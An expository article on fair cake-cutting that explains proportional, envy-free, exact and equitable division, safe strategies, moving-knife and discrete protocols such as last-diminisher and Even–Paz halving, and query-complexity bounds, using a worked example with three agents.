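# Moving-knife and cake-cutting protocols: fair shares secured from one's own preferences alone

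## The cake, the two fairness standards and what a guarantee is

Fair cake-cutting is the problem of dividing one divisible good among several people who may value its parts differently. The "cake" can be a plot of land, a stretch of broadcast time, or an actual cake with chocolate at one end and fruit at the other. The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach took up the problem during the Second World War, as MacTutor's *Knaster* recounts. Steinhaus presented it publicly on 17 September 1947, at a meeting of the Econometric Society in Washington, according to Aziz and Mackenzie's *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (2016). He published a short paper, "The Problem of Fair Division", in 1948.

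Two people can divide a cake fairly by an old rule in which one cuts and the other chooses. If the cutter makes two parts that she values equally, she gets half the cake by her own valuation whichever part is left, and the chooser gets at least half by his own by taking the part he prefers. Neither has to know the other's preferences or trust the other. Much of the theory since Steinhaus aims to keep this feature with more people and stricter standards of fairness.

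The literature usually calls the participants *agents*. A *protocol* is a fixed set of rules under which the agents cut, answer questions or call out, and each ends up with a share. A referee runs the protocol and starts out knowing nothing about anyone's values.

### The cake as an interval

Let the cake C be an interval. Each agent i of the n agents has a private *value measure* vᵢ, which gives every piece X of the cake (one interval, or finitely many) a number vᵢ(X) that is zero or more. Measures are *additive*: if X and Y do not overlap, then vᵢ(X ∪ Y) = vᵢ(X) + vᵢ(Y), so cutting a piece in two does not change its total value. This excludes, for example, someone who wants a plot of land large enough for a house and has no use for half of it. Measures are also *divisible*: for every piece X and every fraction λ between 0 and 1, some part of X is worth exactly λ·vᵢ(X). A cherry that sits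 at a single point and has value to an agent would violate this, because no knife could halve it.

Every moving-knife protocol depends on the value to the left of the knife changing continuously as the knife moves. Kern, Neugebauer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Cutting a Cake Is Not Always a "Piece of Cake"* that it does if the measure on the interval is additive and divisible. Suppose instead that the value jumped by ε as the knife reached a point t. Take an interval ending at t, short enough that everything in it apart from the jump is worth at most ε/2. Any part of that interval is worth at least ε if it includes the jump and at most ε/2 if it doesn't. No part is worth ¾ε, which contradicts divisibility. As a knife slides from a to b, the value to its left therefore passes through every number between the value at a and the value at b, so an agent waiting for the left part to be worth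 a third of the cake will see it reach exactly that value.

On a cake with more than one dimension, the direction of the knife also matters. *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division* (Hill and Morrison, 2008) describes a square cake where everyone cares only about the frosting along the top edge. Although no single point has value, a horizontal knife descending from the top passes all the value in the first instant, so everybody calls stop at once. A knife held at another angle works. The paper also shows that procedures with infinitely many cuts need a stronger form of additivity that holds for infinite sums of pieces. Without it, an agent can value a shrinking piece at more than half the cake after every cut but at nothing in the limit. Neither problem arises when the cake is an interval and there are finitely many cuts.

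Aziz (2026) points out in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that multiplying an agent's values by a positive constant leaves all her comparisons unchanged, so setting the total to 1, as most authors do, is a convenience. The example below uses a total of 60. The cake is the interval [0, 6], divided into six slices of length one, and three agents, Ann, Ben and Cara, want it. Each agent spreads her value evenly within a slice, so half a slice is worth half the slice's value.

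| | [0,1] | [1,2] | [2,3] | [3,4] | [4,5] | [5,6] | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Cara | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Ann cares only about length. Ben likes the last slice best, and Cara likes the last two best. A third of the cake's value is 20 for each of them. Starting from the left end, a piece worth 20 ends at 2 for Ann, 3 for Ben and 4 for Cara.

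### Proportional, envy-free, exact and equitable

An allocation gives each agent i a share Aᵢ, and the shares do not overlap. Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, write the usual fairness standards as formulas. The versions below are for cakes whose total value need not be 1.

| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Proportional | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(C)/n for every agent i |
| Envy-free | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j |
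| Exact | vᵢ(Aⱼ) = wⱼ·vᵢ(C) for every agent i and every piece j, where the fractions wⱼ are given in advance and add up to 1 |
| Equitable | vᵢ(Aᵢ)/vᵢ(C) is the same number for every agent i |

An exact division may have more or fewer pieces than there are agents. Brânzei and Nisan call it perfect when there is one piece per agent and every fraction is 1/n.

Two ways of cutting the example cake show how the standards differ. In both, Ann takes the left piece, Ben the middle and Cara the right. The entries give each agent's values for the left, middle and right pieces, in that order, with the value of the agent's own piece in bold.

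| | Cuts at 2 and 4 | Cuts at 2.4 and 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | **20**, 20, 20 | **24**, 24, 12 |
| Ben | 10, **20**, 30 | 14, **24**, 22 |
| Cara | 10, 10, **40** | 12, 24, **24** |

With cuts at 2 and 4, each agent values their own piece at 20 or more, so the division is proportional. It is not envy-free, because Ben prefers Cara's piece to his own. Moving the cuts to 2.4 and 4.8 removes the envy and also makes the shares equitable, since each agent values their own at 24. The shares are not exact, because Ann values the right piece at 12 and Cara values it at 24. Cutting every slice into three equal strips and giving each agent one strip from each slice produces an exact division, in which all three agents value every share at 20. This requires many cuts and a referee who knows where the slices begin.

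If an allocation uses up the whole cake, envy-freeness implies proportionality. The proof, which Procaccia, Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Cake Cutting*, give in a line or two, concerns one agent at a time. Let agent i envy nobody. By additivity her values of the n shares add up to her value of the cake, and none of them exceeds her value of her own share, so

vᵢ(C) = vᵢ(A₁) + … + vᵢ(Aₙ) ≤ n·vᵢ(Aᵢ).

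Dividing by n gives vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(C)/n. The argument doesn't depend on the other agents' valuations, so an agent who envies no one has her proportional share even if everyone else is dissatisfied.

With two agents, proportionality also implies envy-freeness. The other share is worth vᵢ(C) − vᵢ(Aᵢ) to agent i, which is no more than vᵢ(Aᵢ) exactly when vᵢ(Aᵢ) is at least half of vᵢ(C). With three or more agents, a proportional division can leave envy because a single rival can hold most or all of the rest of the cake's value. Ben's 20 against Cara's 30 is a mild case. Procaccia and colleagues give the extreme one, in which each agent values her own share at 1/n of the cake and her neighbour's at the remaining (n − 1)/n. With three agents and a total of 60, each values her own share at 20 and her neighbour's at 40, yet the division is still proportional.

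The condition that the whole cake be allocated is essential, because if the cake is thrown away, every agent values every share at zero and no one envies anyone. Brânzei and Nisan use this case to show that neither standard is stronger than the other without that condition. Aziz also uses this trivial case. Because values add up, two envy-free allocations of separate parts of a cake combine into an envy-free allocation. A protocol can therefore start from empty shares and add to them without creating envy, though it is difficult to allocate the last of the cake this way.

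Proportionality and envy-freeness compare what one person thinks of several pieces, while equitability compares Ann's satisfaction with Ben's. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, warns that it may make no sense to say that one person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie. Setting everyone's total to 60 makes such a comparison possible by convention, but does not by itself make it meaningful.

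### What an agent can secure alone

The standards so far describe outcomes. The protocols covered here must guarantee something to each agent separately, whoever the other agents are.

A strategy for agent i fixes her move at every point of the protocol. She has a *guarantee* of some outcome if there is a strategy, computed from vᵢ alone, that brings the outcome about whatever the others do. Such a strategy is called a *safe strategy*. She chooses it first, and the others may then do anything, including things that harm them. *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, by Woeginger and Sgall, defines a protocol as fair if every player has a strategy that secures 1/n of the cake by her own measure, even when the other n − 1 players plot together against her. A guarantee against envy is a guarantee that vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every j. If the protocol gives out the whole cake, this also guarantees her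 a proportional share.

Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007), in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake*, go further and postulate that people aim for the largest share they can be sure of, and never risk it for the chance of more. Many people plainly do gamble, but the guarantee does not depend on this postulate. An agent who wants a secure share can have one whether or not the other participants want the same.

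Cut-and-choose is the simplest case. Suppose Ann and Ben divide the example cake and Ann cuts. Her safe strategy is to cut at 3, where each side is worth 30 to her. Ben's safe strategy is to take the side he prefers. He values the left side at 20 and the right at 40, so he takes the right and Ann gets the left. If Ben cuts instead, he cuts at 4, since [0, 4] and [4, 6] are each worth 30 to him, and Ann takes [0, 4], which is worth 40 to her. Either way, both agents secure at least half the cake by their own valuation, and with two agents this also means that neither envies the other.

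The cutter has no other safe cut. If Ann cuts at 3.5, the sides are worth 35 and 25 to her, and the rules let Ben take the left one, whether from taste or spite. If she knew Ben's values, she could cut just short of 4 and expect nearly 40, but her share would then depend on Ben behaving as she predicts. Safe play favours the chooser. Brams and colleagues observe that a cutter who does not know the other's preferences gets exactly half, while the chooser generally gets more. On this cake, any cut between 3 and 4, with Ann on the left, leaves both agents free of envy. A cut at 3.5 would be equitable, at 35 each, but cut-and-choose played safely always lands on one of the two ends of that range.

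Steinhaus's paper also had a method for three people, later known as the lone-divider method. Science News Explores' *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates* describes it. Ann cuts three pieces that she values equally. Ben and Cara each state which pieces they would accept as worth at least a third. Each must accept at least one, because three pieces cannot all be worth less than a third. If Ben accepts two or more, Cara picks first, Ben picks second, and Ann takes the last piece. If Cara is the one who accepts two or more, she and Ben swap places. If each accepts only one piece, each rejects two of the three, so they both reject at least one piece in common. Ann takes a piece they both reject. Ben and Cara both think that more than two thirds of the cake remains, and they divide it by cut-and-choose, which leaves each with more than a third.

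On the example cake, Ann cuts at 2 and 4. Ben would accept either the middle or the right piece, and Cara only the right one. Cara picks the right piece, Ben takes the middle one, and Ann keeps the left one. This is the first of the two divisions in the table above. All three get what the method guarantees, but Ben envies Cara. The rule for two agents prevented envy only because an agent who values their own piece at half the cake or more can't value the other piece more highly.

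A protocol that secures a proportional share for every agent cannot guarantee any of them more than 1/n, because the agents may all value the cake identically. Suppose that under such a protocol Ann, with measure v, had a strategy that secured her more than 1/n. If the other agents also have measure v and play their safe strategies, each of them gets at least 1/n of the cake by that measure. That leaves at most 1/n for Ann, which contradicts the assumption. A protocol can guarantee one agent more by guaranteeing another less, as a rule that gives Ann the whole cake does. When every agent is guaranteed a proportional share, anything an agent gets above 1/n, such as Ben's 40 out of 60, comes from differences in taste that no agent can count on in advance.

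### Questions, lies and moving knives

Cut-and-choose is so short that we can see directly why a dishonest partner does no harm. In longer protocols, each agent answers dozens or thousands of questions, so checking every possible deception by hand would be infeasible. A general argument makes this checking unnecessary, but it requires a precise definition of a question.

In the 1990s the mathematicians Jack Robertson and William Webb described a format that Woeginger and Sgall later made precise. It allows two kinds of *Robertson–Webb query*. To answer Evalᵢ(x, y), agent i states her value of the interval [x, y]. To answer Cutᵢ(x, α), she marks a point y such that [x, y] is worth α to her. Ben's honest answer to Eval(0, 3) is 20, and Cara's to Cut(0, 20) is the point 4. Cut-and-choose takes two queries. The referee asks Ann for Cut(0, 30), which is 3, and then asks Ben for Eval(0, 3). If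 Ben's answer is 30 or more, he gets the left side; otherwise he gets the right. A protocol's complexity is usually measured by the number of queries, though some authors count only the cuts.

The query format is narrow in order to rule out a trick, described by Woeginger and Sgall, that would make any count of cuts meaningless. Each agent makes a single cut at a position whose digits encode all n − 1 points at which she would divide the cake into equal parts, and the referee uses these cuts to work out a fair division in private. An agent who answers queries honestly cannot encode that much in one mark.

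Suppose a protocol gives each agent a fair share by her own measure whenever all agents answer honestly, whatever their value measures are. Let Ann be honest, and let Ben and Cara lie as they please, provided that each one's answers are consistent with some measure, v′ for Ben and v″ for Cara. If these were their real measures and they answered honestly, the referee would hear the same answers and make the same allocation. The protocol guarantees Ann a fair share in that case, so her share is also fair when Ben and Cara lie, whatever their real measures are. The same argument works for envy-freeness, since Ann's freedom from envy depends only on the shares and on her own measure.

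Some lies match no measure. If Ben says [0, 2] is worth 30 and then says [0, 1] is worth 40, the interval [1, 2] would have to be worth −10. *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (Arndt, Moseley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy. When Ben first gives an impossible answer, the referee picks any measure that fits his earlier answers and uses it to answer that question and all later ones for him. The other agents then all behave as if they were honest, so Ann's guarantee still holds.

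The argument applies only to an agent who answers honestly. If Ben replies 35 when the referee asks what [0, 3] is worth to him, he gets the left side, which he really values at 20, while Ann gets the right side, which she values at 30. Woeginger and Sgall remark that a liar in this position "has no right to complain". Hill and Morrison give an example in which two agents both falsely report even values over the whole cake, and each receives a share that is worthless to them. The argument proves that an honest agent is sure of a fair share, but not that honesty brings the largest share.

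Equitability is the one standard on the list that an agent cannot secure in this way. Proportionality, envy-freeness and exactness each split into separate conditions, one on each agent's measure, but equitability between Ann and Ben requires her value of her share to equal his value of his. Suppose Ann had a strategy that made the division equitable whatever Ben did. Her strategy and any fixed behaviour by Ben together determine the two shares. If one share is the entire cake, the division is not equitable. Otherwise, Ben might have behaved in the same way with a measure that puts nearly all the value in his share, or with one that puts hardly any there. The shares and Ann's value of hers are the same in both cases, so the division can be equitable in at most one of them.

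Brams and colleagues show how a liar can take advantage of this without knowing anything about the other agent. Suppose a referee collects Ann's and Ben's full value reports and cuts at the equitable point. If both are honest, the cut is at 3.5 and each gets 35. Now suppose Ben keeps his true halfway point, 4, but pretends that almost everything he likes is at the two ends, reporting 27, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 29 for the six slices. The equitable cut on the reported values moves to about 3.09, which gives Ann 30.9 and Ben, by his true values, 39.1. Brams and colleagues claimed that such lies "assuredly" benefit the liar. Hill and Morrison corrected this by showing that if all agents have the same values, every fair procedure leaves somebody with no more than 1/n, so no lie can be certain to raise a share above that. In the example, Ann still gets at least half the cake by her own values, but the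 division is inequitable even though she was honest.

The general argument does not cover *moving-knife procedures*, in which one or more knives slide continuously over the cake until an agent calls stop. Arndt and colleagues note that such procedures do not fit the Robertson–Webb format, and Brânzei and Nisan wrote that nobody before them had formalised the class. The referee has no list of answers to compare with a possible measure. With one knife this matters little, because an honest agent would call at the point x if [0, x] were worth just enough to her, so any call corresponds to some measure.

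When agents move the knives themselves, they can make moves that would not be honest under any measure. Suppose the rules tell Ben to hold a second knife at the point that halves, by his values, everything to the right of the first. As the first knife moves right, the halving point moves right or stays where it is under every measure. A spiteful Ben can still drag his knife to the left or jerk it across the cake, and no measure would make that motion honest. Ann's safe strategy, meanwhile, may be to wait until two pieces become equal in her eyes. She expects that moment because a difference that changes continuously from below zero to above it has to pass through zero, but if Ben's knife can jump, so can the difference. For each moving-knife procedure, one therefore has to write down the safe strategy and test it against arbitrary calls and movements by the other agents, or add rules that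 limit how the knives may move.

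## One moving knife: a proportional share for any number of agents

Cut-and-choose secures half of the cake for each of two agents. In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published a procedure that uses one moving knife to secure 1/n of the cake for each of n agents. It has three rules.

1. A referee slides a knife over the cake from left to right.
2. Any agent may call stop at any moment. The first to do so receives the piece to the left of the knife and leaves. If several agents call at once, the referee gives the piece to any one of them.
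3. The referee repeats this with the remaining agents and the remaining cake. The last agent takes whatever is left.

Every share is a connected piece, and the referee makes only n − 1 cuts, the fewest that can separate n shares. Hill and Morrison point out that the knife may be crooked or turn a little as it moves, and that the cake may have a hole in the middle or be in several pieces.

### When to call stop

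Let t be Ann's proportional share, v(C)/n by her own measure v. Her safe strategy is to call stop as soon as the piece to the left of the knife is worth t to her. Induction on m, the number of agents still taking part, shows that if the remaining cake is worth at least m·t to Ann, she ends up with at least t.

If m = 1, Ann takes all the remaining cake, which is worth at least t to her. Let m be 2 or more, and suppose the claim holds for m − 1 agents. As the knife moves, the value Ann places on the cake to its left grows continuously from zero to at least m·t, so it reaches t at some point. Ann calls there unless someone has already called. If she gets the piece, it is worth t to her. If another agent gets it, by calling earlier or by winning a tie, the piece is worth at most t to Ann. The rest is then worth at least (m − 1)·t to her, with m − 1 agents left to share it, so by assumption she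 ends up with at least t. At the start m = n and the cake is worth exactly n·t to her, so the claim applies to the whole procedure.

This argument holds whatever the others' reasons for calling when they do, even if they call at random or agree in advance on the calls that would hurt Ann most. The induction relies on what Arndt and colleagues call the *abundance condition*. A part of the cake satisfies this condition if each of the k agents who still have to share it values it at k/n of the whole or more. The older discrete protocols described below rely on the same condition.

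Ann can also adjust her threshold as agents leave. When m agents remain and the remaining cake is R, she calls at v(R)/m. If someone else takes a piece, it is worth at most v(R)/m to her, so she values the rest at no less than v(R)/m per remaining agent. Her threshold therefore never falls. It starts at t, so this strategy also secures t, and it secures more once someone leaves with a piece that Ann values at less than her threshold. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* describes the procedure in this form. In its example with four agents, once one has left, the other three each wait for a third of a remainder that they value at three quarters of the cake or more.

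No other first call is safe for Ann, except one within a stretch that is worth nothing to her. If she calls before the piece is worth t, she gets less than t. If she waits longer, another agent may take a piece that she values at more than t. The remaining cake is then worth less than (n − 1)·t to her and must be shared among n − 1 agents. If the others have the same values as Ann and play safely, she gets less than t. Someone who knows the others' values may still gain by waiting, as the later section on using such knowledge discusses.

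### Why agents who leave early can come to envy

On the example cake, the piece to the left of the knife reaches a value of 20, a third of the total, when the knife is at 2 for Ann, 3 for Ben and 4 for Cara. Ann therefore calls first and takes [0, 2]. Ben and Cara each value the remaining cake, [2, 6], at 50.

If they keep the threshold at 20, Ben calls at 4 and Cara at 4.5, so Ben takes [2, 4] and Cara gets [4, 6]. If they raise it to half the remainder, 25, Ben calls at 4.5 and Cara at 4.75, so Ben takes [2, 4.5]. The entries below give each agent's values for Ann's, Ben's and Cara's shares, in that order, with the agent's own share in bold.

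| | Threshold stays at 20 (cuts at 2 and 4) | Last two halve the remainder (cuts at 2 and 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | **20**, 20, 20 | **20**, 25, 15 |
| Ben | 10, **20**, 30 | 10, **25**, 25 |
| Cara | 10, 10, **40** | 10, 20, **30** |

Both divisions are proportional, but in each, one agent envies another. With the fixed threshold, Ben values his own share at 20 and Cara's at 30. He could have avoided this by waiting until 4.5, where he values the two remaining pieces equally. With the adjusted threshold he does wait, but the extra half slice makes his share worth 25 to Ann, who values her own at 20.

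Ann has no such remedy because she left before the second cut. Her share is worth exactly a third of the cake to her, so the other two are together worth 40. She avoids envy only if the second cut falls at 4, the one point that divides this 40 evenly by her values. Ben and Cara have no reason to cut there, and they do not know where it is. According to Endriss, such procedures fail to prevent envy because they hand out shares one at a time, and an agent who has received hers can no longer influence how the others divide the rest.

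An agent can envy only those who leave after her. Anyone who left before Ann took a piece that she valued at no more than her threshold at the time, and she ends up with at least that much, so she does not envy them. The last agent therefore envies nobody. The first agent to leave, with a piece she values at exactly 1/n of the cake, can envy as many as n − 2 of the others. She cannot envy all n − 1, because their shares are worth (n − 1)/n to her in total and so cannot all exceed 1/n.

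Getting somewhat more than 1/n does not rule out envy either. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example in which Alice values her own share at 7/18 of the cake, more than a third, but values Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18, so she envies Carol. To be certain of envying no one, she would need a share she values at half the cake or more.

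### Trimming and halving

As Endriss notes, no one can watch a moving knife continuously and react at the exact moment the strategy requires. The referee can instead ask each agent to mark where she would call stop, cut at the leftmost mark, and give the piece to the left of the cut to the agent who made that mark. If everybody plays safely, the result is the same as with a moving knife.

This version is close to the protocol that Banach and Knaster devised in the 1940s, now known as the *last-diminisher* protocol. The first agent cuts off a piece and passes it round the others, who may each trim it or pass it on. The last agent to cut or trim the piece must take it, and the trimmings go back to the rest of the cake. The remaining agents then start again, and the final two use cut-and-choose. An agent's safe strategy is to trim the piece to exactly t if it is worth more than t to her, and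 otherwise to pass it on. If she ends up with it, she has t. If someone else does, the piece is worth at most t to her, and the induction applies as before. To keep the shares connected, the agents can mark where they would trim, always working inwards from the right edge of the piece, and cut only at the end of the round.

Suppose Cara goes first on the example cake. She marks 4, Ben moves the mark to 3, and Ann moves it to 2 and takes the piece. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece regardless of the order in which they go.

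With n agents, the first round takes n marks, the second n − 1, and so on down to 2 if the last pair also mark. The total is n(n + 1)/2 − 1, which is 5 for three agents and 54 for ten. This is O(n²), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times n². Researchers call these marks "cuts", even though the knife goes through the cake only n − 1 times. Each mark is a Robertson–Webb Cut query, and the protocol needs no Eval queries.

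Most of this work is wasted, because each round of marks settles only one agent's share. In 1984 the computer scientists Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a way to make better use of each round. Let m agents share an interval, and let h be m/2, rounded down. Each agent marks the point where the left part is worth h/m of the interval to her. The referee cuts at the h-th mark from the left. The h agents with the leftmost marks share the left part, and the others share the right part. Each group repeats the procedure until every agent has her own piece. With seven agents, for example, each marks the point that divides the cake 3 to 4 by her own valuation, and the referee cuts at the third mark.

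An honest agent gets at least a proportional share wherever the others put their marks. If she goes to the left group, her mark is at the cut or to the left of it, so she values the left part at h/m of the interval or more, enough for h agents. If she goes to the right group, her mark is at the cut or to the right of it, so she values the right part at (m − h)/m or more. Both parts therefore satisfy the abundance condition. Each agent makes at most one mark per round, and about log₂ n rounds of halving reduce every group to one agent, so the protocol takes O(n log n) marks. Ten agents make 34 marks in total, and a thousand make 9,976, compared with 500,499 for a thousand agents under the last-diminisher protocol.

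With three agents, h is 1, and the protocol is the same as the moving knife with an adjusted threshold. Ann takes [0, 2], Ben and Cara halve the rest at 4.5, and Ann envies Ben again. With more agents, halving reduces the number of agents anyone can envy. If there are eight, Ann values the part of the cake that goes to the other half of the group at no more than four times her own final share, so she can envy at most three of the four agents there. By the same reasoning, she can envy at most one of the other pair in her own half, and she cannot envy the agent with whom she splits the last piece. She can therefore envy at most four agents, compared with six under the moving knife. *Divide-and-Conquer* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2010) shows that halving minimises the largest number of agents any one agent can envy, within a class of proportional protocols that cut the cake only n − 1 times.

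### How many questions a proportional share costs

In 1948 Steinhaus called the minimal number of cuts an interesting mathematical problem. The answer is known for small groups. Woeginger and Sgall report that Even and Paz found protocols with 3 cuts for three agents and 4 cuts for four, and proved that n − 1 cuts are never enough when n is 3 or more. William Webb showed that five agents need 6 cuts. Robertson and Webb showed that with only n − 1 cuts, the most any protocol can guarantee each agent is 1/(2n − 2) of the cake. For three agents that is a quarter, or 15 out of 60 on the example cake.

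For large groups, Woeginger and Sgall proved that halving is about as good as possible if every share must be connected and evaluations count as much as cuts. Under these conditions, any deterministic protocol needs Ω(n log n) queries in the worst case, meaning at least a constant times n log n. They construct cakes on which only one of the n! left-to-right orders of the agents gives everyone 1/n. Each agent's value is concentrated in tiny clumps, arranged so that asking an agent where the cake reaches i/n of its value reveals only whether her place in the order is before i, at i or after i. Since each question has three possible answers, in the worst case at least a third of the candidate orders remain possible after it, so the referee needs at least log₃(n!) questions. For ten agents that is 14, compared with the 34 that halving uses.

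Edmonds and Pruhs (2011), in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, removed the requirement that shares be connected. Their argument looks at one agent at a time. Shares do not overlap, so at least half of the agents must receive a *thin* share, one no wider than 2/n of the cake's length. Each of these shares must also be *rich*, worth about 1/n of the cake to its owner. Finding a thin, rich piece can take many questions if the value is well hidden. One way to hide it is to divide the cake into thirds, with half of the value in one third and a quarter in each of the others, then divide each third in the same way, and so on. The value per unit of length rises by half with each step into a heavy third and falls by a quarter with each step into a light one, so a thin piece is rich only if roughly two fifths or more of the steps leading to it are heavy. An adversary who answers the questions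 can make the thirds light wherever the referee tries to skip ahead. Each question uncovers only a few heavy thirds, so one agent needs Ω(log n) questions, and n/2 agents need Ω(n log n). The bound holds even if each agent need only receive some fixed fraction of 1/n.

This argument breaks down if the referee may choose at random. Suppose the cake is divided into n successive pieces, each worth 1/n to an agent. Fewer than half of them can be wider than 2/n of the cake's length, so if the referee picks one at random and asks her to mark its two ends, the chance is better than even that a piece worth 1/n to her is no wider than 2/n. For connected shares, randomness helps by at most a constant factor. *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* (Arndt, Pruhs and Tran, 2026) shows that the expected number of queries is still Ω(n log n). Edmonds and Pruhs also have a bound for randomised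 protocols, but it applies when agents' cuts may be slightly inaccurate. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) notes that neither result directly covers exact cuts with shares made up of several intervals. Whether a randomised protocol could manage with O(n) queries in that setting is open.

All these bounds count cuts and evaluations together. Even and Paz considered cuts alone and conjectured that no deterministic protocol could use only O(n). They knew that a randomised one could, because theirs needs marks from only O(log n) agents on average to find the halfway cut, while the rest evaluate those marks. Robertson and Webb wrote in 1998 that they would bet against any substantial improvement on n log₂ n. In 2026 Arndt and colleagues refuted the conjecture with Late-Early, a deterministic protocol that uses O(n) cuts and O(n²) evaluations.

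They had set out to prove the conjecture. Their attempted proof worked for protocols in which all the agents answer a question about one position before going on to the next, as in the last-diminisher protocol and Even–Paz halving. It failed for protocols in which a single agent answers a series of questions, so they looked for such a protocol.

The idea is to find a piece in the middle of the cake that suits one agent and leaves enough on both sides for the others. Let an agent's j-mark be the point that leaves (n − j)/n of the cake to its right by her values. She is *early* at j if her j-mark is among the j leftmost and *late* otherwise. On the example cake, the 1-marks of Ann, Ben and Cara are 2, 3 and 4, and their 2-marks are 4, 5 and 5. Ben is late at 1, and he is early at 2 if the tie with Cara goes his way. The piece between his two marks, [3, 5], is worth 20 to him. Because he is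 late at 1, someone else has a 1-mark further left and is content with the left part. Here that is Ann, who values [0, 3] at 30. Someone also has a 2-mark at least as far right as Ben's, because he is early at 2, and is content with the right part. This is Cara, who values [5, 6] at 20.

With more agents, some may have both their marks inside the chosen piece, so neither side is worth enough to them. Arndt and colleagues noticed that each such agent has a counterpart whose marks lie outside the piece and who would be content on either side. Late-Early uses this slack by comparing two agents' marks, cutting at one of the marks and dividing the agents into two groups. Some agents in a group may value its part at up to 1/n less than the abundance condition requires. But at least one agent in the group values the left end so highly that once she takes a piece worth 1/n to her from that end, the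 rest satisfies the condition again. This guarantees that a proportional division exists and that the protocol can find it.

The protocol needs fewer marks because only two agents make them at each split, whereas Even–Paz halving needs a mark from every agent. To find a split that leaves j agents on one side and n − j on the other, the referee needs O(log min(j, n − j)) marks, which add up to O(n) over all the splits. The other agents have to evaluate each mark, so the number of evaluations can reach O(n²).

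| Protocol | Cuts (marks) | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Last diminisher | O(n²) | none |
| Even–Paz halving | O(n log n) | none |
| Even–Paz, randomised | O(n) on average | O(n log n) on average |
| Late-Early | O(n) | O(n²) |

If all questions count equally, halving is still the best deterministic protocol up to a constant factor, and Late-Early is worse for large groups. Late-Early is better only where marking takes much more effort than evaluating. Arndt and colleagues ask whether a protocol could use O(n) cuts and O(n log n) evaluations. In August 2026 the computer scientist Nisarg Shah announced a protocol, developed with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol, that comes close, with O(n) cuts and O(n^(1+ε)) evaluations for any fixed ε above zero.

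### Between a proportional share and no envy

The moving knife guarantees proportionality but not envy-freeness, the two main standards of fairness. With four or more agents, other standards can fall between these two, and two recent proposals define such standards in different ways.

Chèze (2025), in *Between Proportionnality and Envy-Freeness*, compares an agent with groups of other agents. A division is *k-proportional* if, for every group J of k agents and every agent i in J,

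vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (1/k) · Σ vᵢ(Aⱼ), with the sum taken over all j in J.

In words, each agent thinks she has at least 1/k of what any group of k agents that includes her has received. When k = n, the group is everybody and the condition is proportionality. When k = 2, she thinks she has at least half of what she and any one rival hold together, which is envy-freeness. Equivalently, her share is worth at least as much to her as the average of any k − 1 other shares. It follows that k-proportionality implies (k + 1)-proportionality, because the average of any k other shares is also the average of the averages of all groups of k − 1 of them, and her share is worth at least as much to her as each of those averages.

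Chèze gives an example in which three of four agents each value their own share at 1/3 of the cake, the fourth agent's share at 2/3 and the other two shares at nothing. The division is proportional, since 1/3 is more than 1/4. It is also 3-proportional, since the two other shares each of them values most average 1/3, the same as their own. It is not 2-proportional, because all three envy the fourth agent.

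The moving knife does not guarantee (n − 1)-proportionality, the first step up from proportionality. The agent who calls first holds exactly 1/n by her own values. (n − 1)-proportionality requires that any n − 2 of the other shares be worth at most (n − 2)/n to her in total. Since all n − 1 of them are worth (n − 1)/n, each must be worth at least 1/n, and therefore exactly 1/n. The other agents would have to divide the rest into parts she values equally, like the cut at exactly 4 that Ann needed.

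Some known impossibilities also appear at this first step. A division is *Pareto-optimal* if no other division makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. With connected shares, a proportional division that is Pareto-optimal among connected divisions always exists, but Chèze shows that an (n − 1)-proportional one may not. For example, four agents share a cake of eight slices. Three of them value each slice at 1. The fourth, Dan, values the first slice at 2, the second at nothing and the others at 1 each, so the cake is worth 8 to everyone. By Chèze's argument, every connected 3-proportional division of this cake gives each agent exactly 2. But Dan could take the first slice alone, which is still worth 2 to him, and leave seven slices for the other three, who would be better off with 7/3 each. This division is proportional but not 3-proportional, because Dan values two of the other shares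 at 7/3 and his own at 2.

The other impossibility concerns a pie, a circular cake cut into connected wedges. A proportional and equitable division of a pie always exists, but Chèze proves that for five or more agents there are values for which no division is both equitable and (n − 1)-proportional. Earlier work had shown both impossibilities only for envy-freeness, the strongest condition on the scale. The obstacle therefore arises even when agents compare their shares with the average of n − 2 others, not only when they compare them with a single rival's.

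Mehra and Psomas (2025), in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting*, sought a standard that is stronger than proportionality but easy to reach. They limit how much an agent may value the other agents' shares combined. In the strongest version, CHB-n, any m of the other shares may together be worth at most m/(m + 1) of the cake to her, so one share may be worth at most 1/2, two at most 2/3, and so on. With n agents, the case m = n − 1 is proportionality. Every envy-free division of the whole cake meets the standard, because m shares that are each worth no more to her than her own cannot make up more than m/(m + 1) of the total.

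For three agents, the standard requires that each agent value her own share at no less than a third of the cake and no other share at more than half. Both divisions of this section's example cake meet it, although each contains envy. Ben values Cara's share at 30, exactly half of his 60 for the whole cake. Gasarch's example fails because Alice values Carol's share at 10/18. A division can satisfy either of the two scales without satisfying the other. Chèze's example with four agents is 3-proportional, but one agent values another's share at 2/3, above the limit of 1/2. An agent who values her own share at 0.25 and the others at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15 is within all of Mehra and Psomas's limits but falls short of 3-proportionality.

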